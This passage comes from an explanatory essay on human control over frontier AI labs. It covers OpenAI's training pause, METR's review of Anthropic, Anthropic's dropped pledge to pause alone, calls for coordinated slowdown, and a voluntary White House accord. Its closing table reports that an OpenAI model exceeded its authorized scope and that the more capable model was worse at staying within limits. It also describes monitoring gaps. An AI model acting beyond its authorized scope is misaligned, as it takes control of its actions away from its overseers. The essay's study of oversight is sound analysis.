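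OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. It disclosed the decision on 23 October, about three weeks afterwards, so outsiders had no chance to object before training restarted.

Thresholds that a company sets in advance could let people act before an incident, but someone still has to decide when a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic decides what to do about METR's assessment.

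### A slowdown that nobody wants to make alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable way for the whole world to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, and argued that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who was ahead.

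On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that laboratories embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for others.

In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop alone, and in September it offered to slow down together with others. Both decisions follow the same reasoning as the two insurers, who would each like to keep human review but can't afford to be the only one. A less charitable reading is that Anthropic risked little by calling for coordination that was unlikely to happen. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic's progress was running at nearly twice its earlier rate when Amodei made his call.

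The acceleration doesn't show which reading is right, because a sincere company in that position would also keep going. Steps that a company takes alone and to its own disadvantage are better evidence. Accepting embedded evaluators is a modest example, since they could report something embarrassing.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. OpenAI was in a similar position to Anthropic. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, over the first weekend of September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules while the company published its account of how AI was speeding up its research. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with the call for a slowdown.

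A fine could change the AI companies' incentives, as it would the insurers', but the Trump administration has instead encouraged the AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). A company that broke it might lose some reputation but would not be fined.

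Even competitors willing to slow down would need to verify each other's behaviour, and METR's assessment of Anthropic shows why this is hard. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions in the assessment make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The concern about helping others is reasonable, since publishing those details could undermine a report meant to support a slowdown.

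Evaluators could instead confirm a few agreed facts, such as whether a training run had stayed paused, without revealing research methods. But checking one run would not be enough, as OpenAI's August figures show. A laboratory could keep that run paused and move the computing power to another model, so evaluators would have to see how the laboratory used all its computing power.

### Control at each level

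The table brings together the evidence from both companies. The figures in it are self-reported except for METR's.

| Level | Who can adjust or redirect | Evidence that people kept control | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Researchers who prompt and supervise agents | People intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and no measured work at Anthropic was fully autonomous | Claude's "leads" share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and neither company measures who originates goals |
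| Behaviour | Training and safety teams | OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorized scope and shelved the release | The more capable model was worse at staying within limits, and a decision about release doesn't cover internal use |
| Noticing | Monitoring teams and on-call staff | An alert came after 15 minutes in September | OpenAI took 23 days from the June alert to recognize its part in the July attack, and only about 50 transcripts a week reach a person at Anthropic |
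| Company goals | Executives | OpenAI halted work on its most capable models for 11 days | Computing power moved to other models in August, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume |
| Industry | Companies acting together, and governments | Several rivals backed coordinated pacing, and two promised embedded evaluators | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, METR found its progress running 1.9 times as fast as before, and the White House accord is voluntary |
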